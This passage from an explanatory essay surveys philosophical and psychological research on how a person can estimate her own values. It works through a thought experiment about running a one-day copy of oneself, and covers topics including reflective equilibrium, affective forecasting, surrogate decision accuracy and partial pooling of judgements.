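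Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave philosophers and other academics a version of this problem, along with trolley cases. Wording and order affected the philosophers no less than the other academics, even when the philosophers said they were experts on the issue or had already held a stable opinion. Making people wait and encouraging them to think of other ways to describe the case didn't reduce these effects.

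This matters for anyone who hopes to get reliable intuitions by thinking harder, because the philosophers had training and familiar cases, which the woman lacks. However, an effect on group averages doesn't show that every judgement is unstable. Many people in these studies would presumably have given the same answer in either order, and an intuition that stays the same despite such changes is better evidence than one that doesn't.

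The woman could test her own intuitions by imagining the offer after thinking about a forgotten evening and, on another day, after thinking about a deathbed. She could also replace "the copy ends" with "the copy dies". If her answer moves from +3 to −4 on the ten-point scale, she shouldn't simply trust the average of −0.5, because she has no evidence that the two settings are equally fair ways to ask. The test also becomes less informative each time, because she'll remember her earlier answers and may try to be consistent with them.

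### Predicting how a result will feel

Outcome intuitions often rest on a guess about future feelings. The woman might dislike the idea of the copy because she expects weeks of guilt, or like it because she imagines her relief once the paperwork is done. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues found that people making such predictions often overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, a tendency they call the *impact bias*.

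In one of their studies, published in 1998, junior professors expected that winning or losing a permanent post would make a large difference to their happiness for years. Former junior professors who had missed out within the past five years were not reliably less happy than those who had succeeded. The comparison is imperfect because these were not the people who made the predictions. In 2003, Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert followed students whose university assigned them to houses by lottery. The students expected their happiness to depend heavily on which house they got, but a year later those in desirable and undesirable houses were about equally happy.

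Gilbert and Wilson give two main explanations. People who imagine an event tend to forget everything else that will be going on in their lives. In a study of college football fans, those who first described how they would spend their time after a game made less extreme predictions about how its result would affect them. People also overlook how good they are at making sense of bad news. A professor who loses her post may soon decide that she never liked the department, but she doesn't foresee this.

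Linda Levine and colleagues (2012) argued that some of the bias came from the questions. Researchers typically asked people how they would feel if something happened, which people understood as how they would feel about the event. Afterwards, the researchers asked them how they felt in general. Someone can be very unhappy about an election result but fairly cheerful in general. Levine and colleagues found that predictions were much more accurate when both questions were clearly about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias also appeared in studies with matching questions. The two groups disagree mostly about how large the bias is and how often it occurs. A person who overestimates all her feelings may still be right about which of two results will upset her more, and that is often what she needs to know.

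The research gives the woman reason to expect less guilt, and less lasting relief, than she imagines. It gives her less reason to discount the copy's dread. People recover from bad news partly because time passes and other things happen to them, but the copy has only one day, which it spends in an office.

Her feelings are also only a rough guide to her values. Even if she correctly predicts that her guilt will be gone by Thursday, that doesn't show that running the copy was acceptable by her standards, because people can get used to things they still think are wrong.

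### Results that a person may be unable to value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that some outcomes pose a deeper problem than inaccurate prediction. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she considers choices such as having a first child or, in her more fanciful example, becoming a vampire. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. To choose by the standard rule of decision theory, a person has to put a worth on each result she might bring about.
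2. In some choices, the worth of a result depends mainly on what it would be like for her to live through it.
3. With some of these results, she can't know what living through them is like until she has done it.
4. Without that knowledge, she can't put a worth on them.
5. So she can't make these choices rationally by the standard rule.

Premise 2 doesn't hold for every choice. Someone may have a child because she thinks family life is worthwhile, or refuse to become a vampire because vampires drink people's blood. Neither reason depends on what the experience is like. Paul can reply that many people want to make such choices by imagining what their lives would be like, and that they would have to give up this way of choosing.

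A different objection to Premise 4 is that a person can know roughly how good or bad something is without knowing exactly what it is like. For example, people know that being eaten by a shark would be terrible without having experienced it. Paul accepts that such cases exist. Her argument applies best to experiences that could plausibly turn out to be either wonderful or awful.

In those cases too, Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, has a reply. He says a person who doesn't know what a result is worth to her can treat its worth as one more uncertain fact. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 70% chance that the copy's day would be worth +5 by her standards and a 30% chance that it would be worth −20. Its expected worth is 3.5 − 6 = −2.5, and she can use that figure in the standard rule. This answers the claim that she can't apply the rule at all, but she still needs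 a basis for the 70%. A prospective parent can ask other parents, but the woman has no one to ask because nobody has ever been a one-day copy.

Paul adds that some experiences also change what a person cares about. Someone who dreads parenthood may become a parent who wouldn't give it up for anything. Even if she knew how likely each outcome was, she would still have to decide whether to judge the choice by her present values or by the ones she would acquire. Pettigrew suggests giving weight to her values at different times, but she then has to choose the weights.

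The same difficulty arises within the copy's single day. The copy starts the day with the woman's values and remembers agreeing, but by evening it may want very badly to go on living. Its objection would be important evidence about her values, because the copy started with them and then learned what the situation was like. She could get this evidence by running a copy and asking it, but running a copy is the act she is trying to judge.

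### When to trust an intuition

The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 2014 that intuitions are often more intelligent than psychologists acknowledge. In his view, people and other mammals learn what to like and dislike through flexible systems that combine information from a wide range of experience, so an intuition can reflect something a person has learned but can't put into words. He imagines a defence lawyer who has a strong case but senses that she isn't persuading the jury. Her uneasiness grows until she drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins.

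Railton also reinterprets a case that other researchers had used to argue that intuitions are unreasonable. A brother and sister sleep together once, use several forms of birth control and come to no harm. Most people condemn them and then struggle to explain why. Railton replies that the siblings took a serious risk with their relationship and were lucky. People's disapproval may reflect a sound sense of that risk, which was real even though things turned out well.

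Greene agrees that people learn their intuitions and that the learning can be sophisticated. But he replies that any such learning needs both *good data*, meaning experience representative of the cases where the person will use the intuition, and a *good trainer*, meaning feedback that rewards what she actually values. In his example, someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not when ice fishing in Manitoba. And if her instructor praised her for catching the wrong fish, more practice wouldn't help.

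Greene argues that intuitions about the footbridge case rest on experience that doesn't fit it. In ordinary life, violence against an innocent person nearly always makes things worse, so people learn to recoil from it. The case stipulates that violence produces the best available result. Someone who still recoils is applying a lesson she learned where that hardly ever happens. Greene compares her to a well-fed rat that keeps pressing a lever for food. She may know that the usual connection between act and result doesn't hold, but she still feels horror. He concludes that philosophers shouldn't test moral theories against intuitions about strange imagined cases.

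Railton can answer that people's reactions are subtler than an aversion to pushing. In one of his examples, a terrorist with a bomb is about to board a bus, and someone saves the passengers by pushing an innocent person into the terrorist. Railton finds in informal surveys that most people approve. Greene replies that they may still feel the aversion but find it easier to override. He adds that even if the aversion is more finely tuned than he thinks, people learned it from past experience, which may not be representative. Railton accepts the general point, and has written that intuitions based on unrepresentative or biased experience will be unrepresentative or biased too.

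They therefore disagree less about how intuitions work than about how often people use them outside the range of what they have learned. Both views fit the advice of the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who recommends trusting an intuition when past experience is representative of the present situation and came with plenty of valid feedback, and being careful otherwise. The lecture slides *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* point out that it can be hard to tell when this care is needed. In other fields, such as judging how objects move, even experts have intuitions that fail in quite ordinary situations. Someone's intuitions may likewise fail in a moral case that looks familiar.

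Greene's argument also needs some adjustment for a person estimating her own values. He asks which moral judgements are correct, and observes that when two people's intuitions conflict, at least one of them must be wrong. But two people can disagree about the footbridge and both be right about what they themselves value. How someone acquired her horror of violence also doesn't settle whether it is one of her values, since she may endorse it even in the rare case where violence would save lives. Greene still gives her a good reason to ask whether the influences behind the horror should count as errors before she relies on it as evidence.

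The offer of the copy has familiar and unfamiliar parts, so the woman doesn't have to trust or reject her reaction as a whole. She can ask what experience she has with each part.

| Part of the offer | Relevant experience | How far to trust her intuition |
|---|---|---|
| The copy may dread the evening | Her own dread of other endings, and what she has seen in people who were dying | Fairly far |
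| She agrees the night before to a day of dull work | Evening promises that she had to keep the next morning | Fairly far |
| The copy ends, but nearly all its memories survive in her | Deaths, after which no such mind remained, and evenings she has forgotten | Not far |

She has made promises cheerfully at night and resented them at seven the next morning, and she knows roughly how binding they seemed then. That experience is good training for her intuitions about promises, so if she has a strong intuition that the copy's earlier agreement justifies the dull work, she has some reason to believe it. The intuition doesn't extend to the copy's ending, since none of her promises required her to die.

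Greene's preference for thinking about consequences doesn't help much with the ending either. With a good model of the world, she can predict what will happen to the copy, but she still has to decide how bad it is, and her intuitions about outcomes also come from a life without copies. The ending may seem like a terrible loss if she reacts as she would to a death, or seem to matter very little if she reacts as she would to a forgotten evening. She has plenty of experience with both, but she can't use it to determine which one the copy's ending resembles.

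## Intuitions about patterns, and principles

Suppose the woman imagines many versions of the company's offer and notices that she leans towards accepting when she would get the free day, and towards refusing when a stranger would get it. This pattern only summarises intuitions she already had. If she then asks herself whether it should matter who gets the free day, and thinks it shouldn't, she has learned something new. Her disapproval of the pattern is a *pattern intuition*, the fourth source on Hanson's list.

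A pattern across many of a person's intuitions is unlikely to be noise, but it could come from her values or from a bias. If she approves of the pattern, she has some reason to think it comes from her values and to expect it in unfamiliar cases too. If she disapproves, she has reason to suspect a bias.

People often disapprove of patterns in their own judgements. *Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer 2008) discusses an example from the philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes clean, but not seriously wrong to give nothing to famine relief. Unger argued that people react differently because the drowning child's suffering is more conspicuous. Yet most people deny that conspicuousness makes a moral difference. If Unger is right, these views conflict, and the intuition about the pattern doesn't determine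 which one to give up. Singer and Unger give up the lenient judgement about famine relief, and so have to accept that people should give away nearly everything they own. Someone who can't believe that might decide that conspicuousness matters after all.

A *principle* also covers many cases, but a theorist proposes it because it fits people's judgements about those cases, and the people themselves may never have noticed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, judgements, whether particular or general, express a person's moral outlook, while a principle is a candidate representation of that outlook. One example is the rule of multiplying worths by probabilities. Few people would discover it by looking over their own choices, and a person could follow it without liking it. If she reads the rule and approves of it, her approval is a pattern intuition,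 which she can count in addition to the rule's fit with her choices.

### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a way to handle clashes between rules and judgements while asking what justifies the rules of logic. He argued that people change a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. In his view, the resulting agreement is the only justification that either the rules or the inferences need.

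John Rawls took a similar approach to ethics. In a 1951 paper he proposed collecting the judgements that reasonable, well-informed people make with confidence, and looking for principles that would lead to the same judgements. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he put more weight on adjusting both the judgements and the principles, and called the result *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with her considered judgements, leaving out any that she made hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when she stood to gain. By this test, the woman should ignore an eager yes from the night before her tax return is due. She then looks for principles that closely match her remaining judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she is less willing to keep, and repeats this until they agree.

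The philosopher Sharon Street objects that if most of the judgements people start with are mistaken, comparing them with each other won't bring anyone closer to the truth. Huemer replies with a story about six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same number plate, and the other four report four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but a detective can still be confident in the plate that two of them reported. If witnesses picked six-character plates at random, the chance that two of the six would pick the same wrong one is about one in 145 million.

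However, the witnesses hadn't spoken to each other, whereas the woman's intuitions all come from one life in one culture. Several of them may therefore agree because they share a cause. If her intuitions about promises and about forgotten evenings supported the same principle, that would be stronger evidence for it than agreement between two intuitions about slightly different copies.

### A model of the adjustment

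Goodman and Rawls didn't say how much fit a person should give up for a simpler principle. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a model with rules exact enough for a computer to follow. In the model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, with the logical relations between them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contain less obvious contradictions. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list.

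The model scores each combination of commitments and theory by three standards. *Account* measures how closely the theory's consequences match her commitments. *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences. *Faithfulness* measures how many of her initial commitments she has kept, and she loses nothing by adding new ones. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues chose for their examples, the total score is

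Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

She first picks the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything.

The paper's main example uses seven abstract sentences, defined only by their logical relations to one another. The same relations hold between two rules about copies and five more specific sentences. Under the *mind rule*, the end of a conscious mind is always a serious loss. Under the *memory rule*, the serious loss is that of a person's memories, and her end matters only if her memories are lost with her.

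| Sentence | Mind rule | Memory rule |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's death would be a serious loss | True | True |
| A dog's death would be a serious loss | True | Left open |
| The end of a one-day copy is a serious loss | True | False |
| The end of a one-minute copy is no serious loss | False | True |
| Losing all her memories would be a serious loss, even if she stayed conscious | Left open | True |

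Suppose the woman starts by accepting all five sentences and has no view on the rules. The sentences are consistent with each other, but neither rule fits them all. The rules do equally well, so the model chooses between them at random. If it picks the memory rule, the process runs like this:

1. She adopts two principles, the memory rule and the sentence about the dog (Z = 0.9705).
2. She accepts everything that follows from them and gives up her belief that the one-day copy's end is a serious loss (0.9867).
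3. She removes the dog from her theory, because one principle is simpler than two (0.9908).
4. She gives up her belief about the dog, because her theory no longer supports it (0.9918).

The memory rule alone would have scored only 0.9517 in the first step. It would have missed two of her commitments, and in this model each further miss costs more than the one before. (Account is 1 − (m/7)², where m adds 1 for every commitment the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every consequence she hasn't accepted.)

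She therefore concludes that ending the copy is no serious loss. If the random choice had gone the other way, she would have reached the opposite conclusion with the same score. Her starting judgements can break the tie. If she had also thought that the one-minute copy's end was a serious loss, she would have adopted the mind rule. But she would then have given up her belief that losing all her memories would be serious, even though the mind rule doesn't contradict it. With these weights, keeping a belief that the theory doesn't support lowers the score more than abandoning it does. Most people would presumably keep the belief and accept a less tidy theory.

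The process always stops, because there are finitely many combinations and no step lowers the score. It can stop before reaching the best combination, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points, and it reached the highest possible score from 95% of them. In 75% of the successful runs, the theory's consequences also matched the commitments exactly. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

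In later simulations with the model, people who started from different views ended up agreeing more than they had at first, but they did not all reach the same answer. Other simulations compared the model with a cautious method that stays close to a person's initial views. The model did better only with certain weights, generally those that favoured account and systematicity. So even someone who follows the procedure perfectly may get an answer that depends on her starting point and on weights she has to choose herself.

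### When a choice breaks a principle

Decision theorists have stated the principles for choosing between gambles exactly, so experiments on gambling can show what people do when a principle and a choice conflict. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a famous example in the early 1950s, and the statistician Leonard Savage later described it as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
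|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred A to B and D to C. No set of worths for the prizes can justify both preferences. Under the standard rule, preferring A to B means that 0.11u(500,000) is greater than 0.10u(2,500,000) + 0.01u(0), once the prize that A and B share on tickets 12–100 cancels out. Preferring D to C means that 0.11u(500,000) is less than that same sum.

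These preferences break *independence*, an axiom Savage endorsed, which holds that results two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Savage asked himself what he would want if he knew he held one of the first eleven tickets. He found he would want the certain $500,000, so he switched from D to C. He wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original preferences.

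Other people were harder to persuade. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) gave participants written arguments for and against the axiom and let them reconsider their choices. Many still made choices that violated it. They may have rejected the axiom or failed to see how it applied.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people make mistakes by their own standards. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, which of six axioms they wanted to follow, presenting each axiom with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each axiom, participants could accept it and have it determine their choices, or choose for themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. They also saw a reversed version of every axiom. For example, under *transitivity*, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C, while under the reversed rule she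 should choose C. On average, about 85% of participants accepted an axiom and about 10% accepted a reversed rule.

The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had accepted, and let them drop the axiom, change their choices, do both or do neither. They also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, which focused on independence and its reverse. The table shows the main responses.

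| Rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

The students usually sided with the axiom when they resolved a conflict, which suggests that many of their original choices were mistakes by their own standards. They were less attached to independence than to transitivity, so Savage's response to Allais's example may not be typical.

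The online results are a reason for caution, because people who had accepted the reversed version of independence changed their choices to fit it as often as people who had accepted the real axiom. Some may have been deferring to whatever rule they were shown. People with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning were also more likely to change their choices than to drop independence (36% against 17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on the question since 2010, so the evidence is still thin.

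People can revise moral principles more easily. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked 195 people online how far they agreed that, in life-or-death situations, one should always do whatever it takes to save the most lives. Most people agree strongly with this principle. Just before answering, some participants judged whether a surgeon may kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, which nearly everybody rejects. The rest read an unrelated story.

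About six hours later, 67 of the participants returned and rated the principle again. Among them, those who had judged the transplant case had initially rated the principle lower, by 0.79 standard deviations, and the gap was still 0.59 when they returned. They might have remembered their first rating and tried to be consistent, so a second experiment asked for a rating only after the delay. Horne and colleagues report that participants revised their belief in both experiments. Participants had no chance to change their minds about the transplant, so the results show that a case can weaken belief in a principle, but not how often people would keep the principle and change their judgment of the case instead.

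### Whether general intuitions deserve more trust

Huemer argues that some general intuitions should count for more than intuitions about cases. He thinks intuitions about particular cases, and about fairly specific rules such as "adultery is wrong", are the most prone to bias, partly because they arouse stronger emotions. Natural selection could have shaped people's attitudes to incest or to their own children, but is unlikely to have shaped their views on abstract rules that their ancestors never considered. A culture also has definite rules about who may marry whom, but often has no clear position on abstract questions.

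Abstract intuitions have their own weakness, which Huemer calls *overgeneralisation*. People tend to judge a general claim by the examples that come to mind most easily. His example is the claim that if X caused Y, then Y wouldn't have happened without X. This sounds obvious until one imagines two assassins who fire at the same man. The first bullet to arrive kills him, but the other would have killed him anyway.

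Huemer puts most trust in *formal* intuitions, which restrict how judgements can fit together without calling anything good or bad. One is that "better than" is transitive. Another is that if it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both. He thinks people can see why such rules must hold, and don't just generalise from examples. People call a proposed counterexample to transitivity a paradox, but they simply drop the claim about causes once they hear about the assassins.

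The students' attachment to transitivity fits this view. But independence is just as formal, and they left nearly half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Being formal may protect a rule from some biases without making it part of what a person values.

Huemer shows how a formal rule could overturn a moral conviction. The rule is that if two actions are each wrong, doing both is wrong. Suppose one action would harm Ann by 1 and benefit Bob by 2, and a second would harm Bob by 1 and benefit Ann by 2. Many people think it is wrong to harm one person for a slightly greater benefit to another, so they might call each action wrong. The rule then implies that doing both is wrong, even though it would leave Ann and Bob each better off by 1. Huemer suspects that the objection to harming should be given up, but he leaves the question open. Someone who wants to keep the objection could say that each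 action stops being wrong if she also does the other.

Huemer believes in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and he uses "bias" to mean whatever leads people away from them. His argument therefore needs the same adjustment as Greene's when a person uses it to estimate her own values. A mother's special concern for her children probably has an evolutionary origin, but it can still be one of her deepest values.

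A more direct objection is that a principle may appeal to people only because they haven't pictured its consequences. Lerner and Leslie (2013) argue against favouring general principles over judgements about cases, citing evidence that people often accept false generalisations such as "all ducks lay eggs", although male ducks don't. Someone might likewise agree that one must always save the most lives when she believes only that saving more lives is usually better. Powers points out in *Moral Overfitting* that a moral theory with exceptions can still be a useful model. But that is little help in an unfamiliar case, which might be one of the exceptions.

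The woman can guard against this by working out what each rule implies before asking whether she approves. Under the mind rule, a company that ran ten thousand one-minute copies overnight would have caused ten thousand serious losses. She may find that absurd, but her reaction is another intuition about an unfamiliar case. The memory rule implies that a relative with severe dementia would already be mostly lost, and that his death would add little to the loss. If she has looked after someone like that, she has far better grounds for judging this consequence than for judging the end of a copy.

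## What other people's choices and judgements add

If the woman asked everyone she knows about the one-day copy, she could use their answers in three ways. Her sister may be like her, so the sister's horror would suggest that the woman would feel it too on a calmer day. A friend who once lost a week to amnesia can serve as a witness to an experience she hasn't had. A philosopher who has written a book about copies may offer a finished view that she could adopt whole, which is what Hanson means by others' synthesis.

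Careful thinking doesn't make up for a difference in values. If the philosopher and the woman care about quite different things, she may learn very little about her own answer from his, even if he has worked on the question for thirty years.

### Asking someone who has been there

People often misjudge how an event will make them feel. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested whether a stranger's report of an event helps people predict their feelings better than imagining it does. In the first experiment, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and read his profile. Others learned only how much a woman they didn't know had enjoyed dating him. The second group predicted more accurately. In the second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's critical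 assessment of their personality. Those who knew only how a stranger had felt on receiving the assessment predicted more accurately than those who read it.

The participants expected the opposite. The Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) reports that both groups of women said afterwards they would rather have the photograph and profile next time. Gilbert attributes this to people overestimating how much they differ from one another.

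Gilbert and colleagues point out that a stranger's report is a better guide than imagination when people differ little and imagination errs a lot, and a worse guide when the reverse is true. Suppose two women's enjoyment of the same date typically differs by 2 points out of 10, and a guess from a profile is typically wrong by 3. A woman should then rely on the stranger's report. If the figures were reversed, she should rely on the profile. The researchers didn't claim to know which situation is more common.

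Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, noted that the participants who relied on a stranger had to, because the experimenters had told them nothing else. In ordinary life, people usually know something about the event as well. Walsh and Ayton found in five studies of their own that other people's reports improved predictions, but participants gave these reports too little weight, especially when they also had a description of the event.

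Nobody has been a one-day copy, so the woman has to ask people who have experienced something partly similar. Some sedatives leave a patient awake and talking during a procedure that he can't remember afterwards. He can tell her what it is like to have lost an hour, and he may say that it doesn't trouble him. But he has forgotten the hour itself, so he can't tell her what it is like to live through time knowing it will be lost, as the copy would all day.

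She should also separate what a witness noticed from how he judged it. "I kept checking the clock" tells her about the experience, but "It didn't matter" also reflects his standards, which may differ from hers.

### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Medicine has a large body of evidence on whether people know the values of those close to them. When a patient can't communicate, most American states direct doctors to ask a representative, usually a relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. Doctors and lawyers call this standard *substituted judgement*.

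*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies that tested how accurately representatives predict patients' treatment preferences. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined scenarios, such as a coma from which they were unlikely to wake, and their representatives separately guessed the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the guesses were right about 68% of the time. Representatives the patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would have appointed. Several studies found that doctors were even less accurate.

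Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the representatives in 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why both figures exceed 68%.

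Representatives may often guess correctly just because most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and representatives considered a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. The representatives guessed correctly for 192 patients, or 96%, but 195 patients wanted the drug, so someone who said yes every time would have been right for 97.5%. A measure called *kappa* corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from how common each answer is. Kappa was 0.18 for the drug and −0.02 in another scenario. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that representatives are no better than chance. That is too strong if chance means a coin toss, given their 68% accuracy, but it is close to the truth in the stroke study after correcting for how common each answer was.

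Talking beforehand may help less than families hope. According to *I Wish I Knew*, discussing a partner's wishes seems mainly to make people less likely to say they don't know them. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review with a median agreement of 71%, includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs that linked earlier discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy.

One problem is that people mix their own wishes into their guesses about what someone else would want. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that partners meant to respect each other's wishes but could not entirely set their own aside. Patients' wishes can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* estimates that about 30% of patients change their wishes in ways nobody could foresee.

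If the woman's husband tells her, "You'd never forgive yourself for running that copy," he may be describing his own reaction. She could ask him what he would do about a copy of himself. His answer would be evidence about him, and she could decide separately how much she resembles him.

### Finding people with similar values

People who resemble her should be more useful than people at random, but she first has to find out who they are. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) illustrates the problem with Sofia, who is choosing between two superhero films. Her five friends have seen both, and on average they rate *Batman* above *Fantastic Four*, 3.2 to 2.6. One of them, Bob, prefers *Fantastic Four*, 2.5 to 2. He gave the three films Sofia has seen exactly the same ratings as she did, so she could follow him instead of the group.

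To see which strategy works better, the researchers used 100 jokes that 14,000 people had each rated. They simulated people who had heard only some of the jokes and had to predict, from the ratings of about 250 other people, which of two new jokes they would find funnier.

With only a few jokes to go on, the best strategy for more than four fifths of people was to average the opinions of everyone, or of everyone whose taste didn't seem opposed to theirs. Giving more weight to similar people worked better than the simple average only after about 15 jokes. Following the single most similar person was almost never best. Sofia and Bob have three films in common, so their perfect match could easily be luck, and she would do better to use the group's average.

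That advice fails people with unusual tastes. For people whose sense of humour ran against the average, following the crowd did worse than tossing a coin. They gain most from finding a few others like them, but to discover that their tastes are unusual, they first need to have experienced some of the same things as other people.

The woman lacks shared judgements about copies. A colleague may agree with her about fifty films and most political questions but see a copy's ending differently. The people in the joke study had also heard the jokes they rated, whereas her friends' opinions of the copy, and any average of them, would be based on what they imagine.

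### Partial pooling

The woman doesn't have to choose between her own reaction and everyone else's. *Partial pooling* is a statistical method for setting an estimate somewhere between the two. If r is her reading and m is the group's average, the estimate is

m + w(r − m), where w = s² / (s² + σ²)

Here σ² is the error variance of her reading, which measures how far a single answer tends to stray from her real standard, and s² is the variance of the real standards within the group. The weight w comes from assuming that both kinds of variation follow a bell curve.

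Suppose she rates how serious a loss it would be if the copy ended, and answers 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Her error variance is 4, so her answers are typically off by about 2. The group's average answer is 5.

| Variance within the group (s²) | Weight on her own departure from the average (w) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6 |
| 4 | 4/8 | 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 |

In a group whose members hardly differ, an 8 is more likely to be a passing mood than a real difference from the others, so the estimate moves most of the way back to 5. In a more varied group, her 8 is more likely to reflect a real difference. More evidence about herself also keeps the estimate closer to her own answer. If she asked herself on four days, with independent noise, and averaged 8, her error variance would be 1 and the estimate would be 6.5 even in the uniform group.

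The formula doesn't specify which group to use, and she belongs to several, including some whose averages she has never considered. If her family averages 5 and her fellow software engineers average 2, each with a variance of 1, pooling with her family gives 5.6, and pooling with the engineers gives 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.2.

She also needs to know the average rather than guess it. In the points game that Stanley and colleagues studied, players started out expecting others to dislike being behind more than being ahead, but the choosers' decisions showed the opposite. If she combines her intuition with a guess about what others think, she may add a second error to her own.

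*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied partial pooling to moral dilemmas, using data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The model gives each person a set of weights on features such as youth, sex, or crossing on a red light. The difference between the weighted totals for the two sides determines the probability that the person will make the car swerve. The model assumes that each person's weights vary around the average for their group.

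Every visitor in the test had made 13 judgements. The researchers fitted the model to the first eight and predicted the last five, using samples of between 4 and 128 people. The pooled model predicted better than models that gave everyone the same weights, and better than one that treated each person separately. Adding more people made no difference to the separate model, because it used only a visitor's own earlier judgements to predict their later ones. But the five test dilemmas were of the same kind as the first eight, so the result doesn't show that pooling works for unfamiliar cases.

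The model could still help with those, because it also estimates which weights are correlated and can therefore use a person's view on one feature to predict her view on another. Kim and colleagues give the example that a culture that highly values infants should also value pregnancy.

Suppose a survey found that people who think severe dementia has already taken most of a person away also tend to see a copy's ending as a minor loss, and that respondents' seriousness ratings for a death after severe dementia and for the copy's ending had a correlation of 0.6. If the woman has cared for someone with dementia and rates such a death one standard deviation above the average, the best linear prediction is that she would rate the copy's ending 0.6 standard deviations above the average for that question. This prediction would combine her own judgement about dementia with a connection found in other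 people's answers. It would still depend on what respondents imagined about copies and on whether the connection holds for her.

### When many people agree

If twenty friends all dislike the idea of the copy, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. Each friend's answer can differ from the woman's own standard because his values differ from hers or because he has made a mistake. If the same influences have affected all of them, their errors will tend to be in the same direction.

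When the errors of n people have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. For 20 friends with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Asking a hundred more would hardly help, since at that correlation no number of friends can be worth more than two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the same 20 friends would be worth about 6.9.

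Three people whose errors were independent would therefore tell her more than her 20 friends, if each were as reliable as one of the friends. But they might be less reliable, because somebody from another country and generation is less likely to share her values, even if he is also less likely to have absorbed her friends' mistakes.

Her friends may also have influenced one another. If one of them condemned the copy over dinner and the others then agreed, she has heard closer to one opinion than to six. She would learn more by asking each of them in writing before they discuss it.

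The correlation depends on what she counts as an error, so she can't simply look it up. If she and her friends all recoil from copies, their answers would look the same whether they had learned to respect every mind from the same religious upbringing or had all seen the same horror film. Their agreement may reflect a value they really share if it comes from the upbringing, but probably not if it comes from the film.

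### Group data or a person's own words

The medical results led to a proposal to predict patients' wishes with statistics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with a formal version in 2014, which they called a *patient preference predictor*. They suggested surveying many people about medical scenarios and about their own age, religion, attitudes and experiences, then using the results to predict what a similar patient would want.

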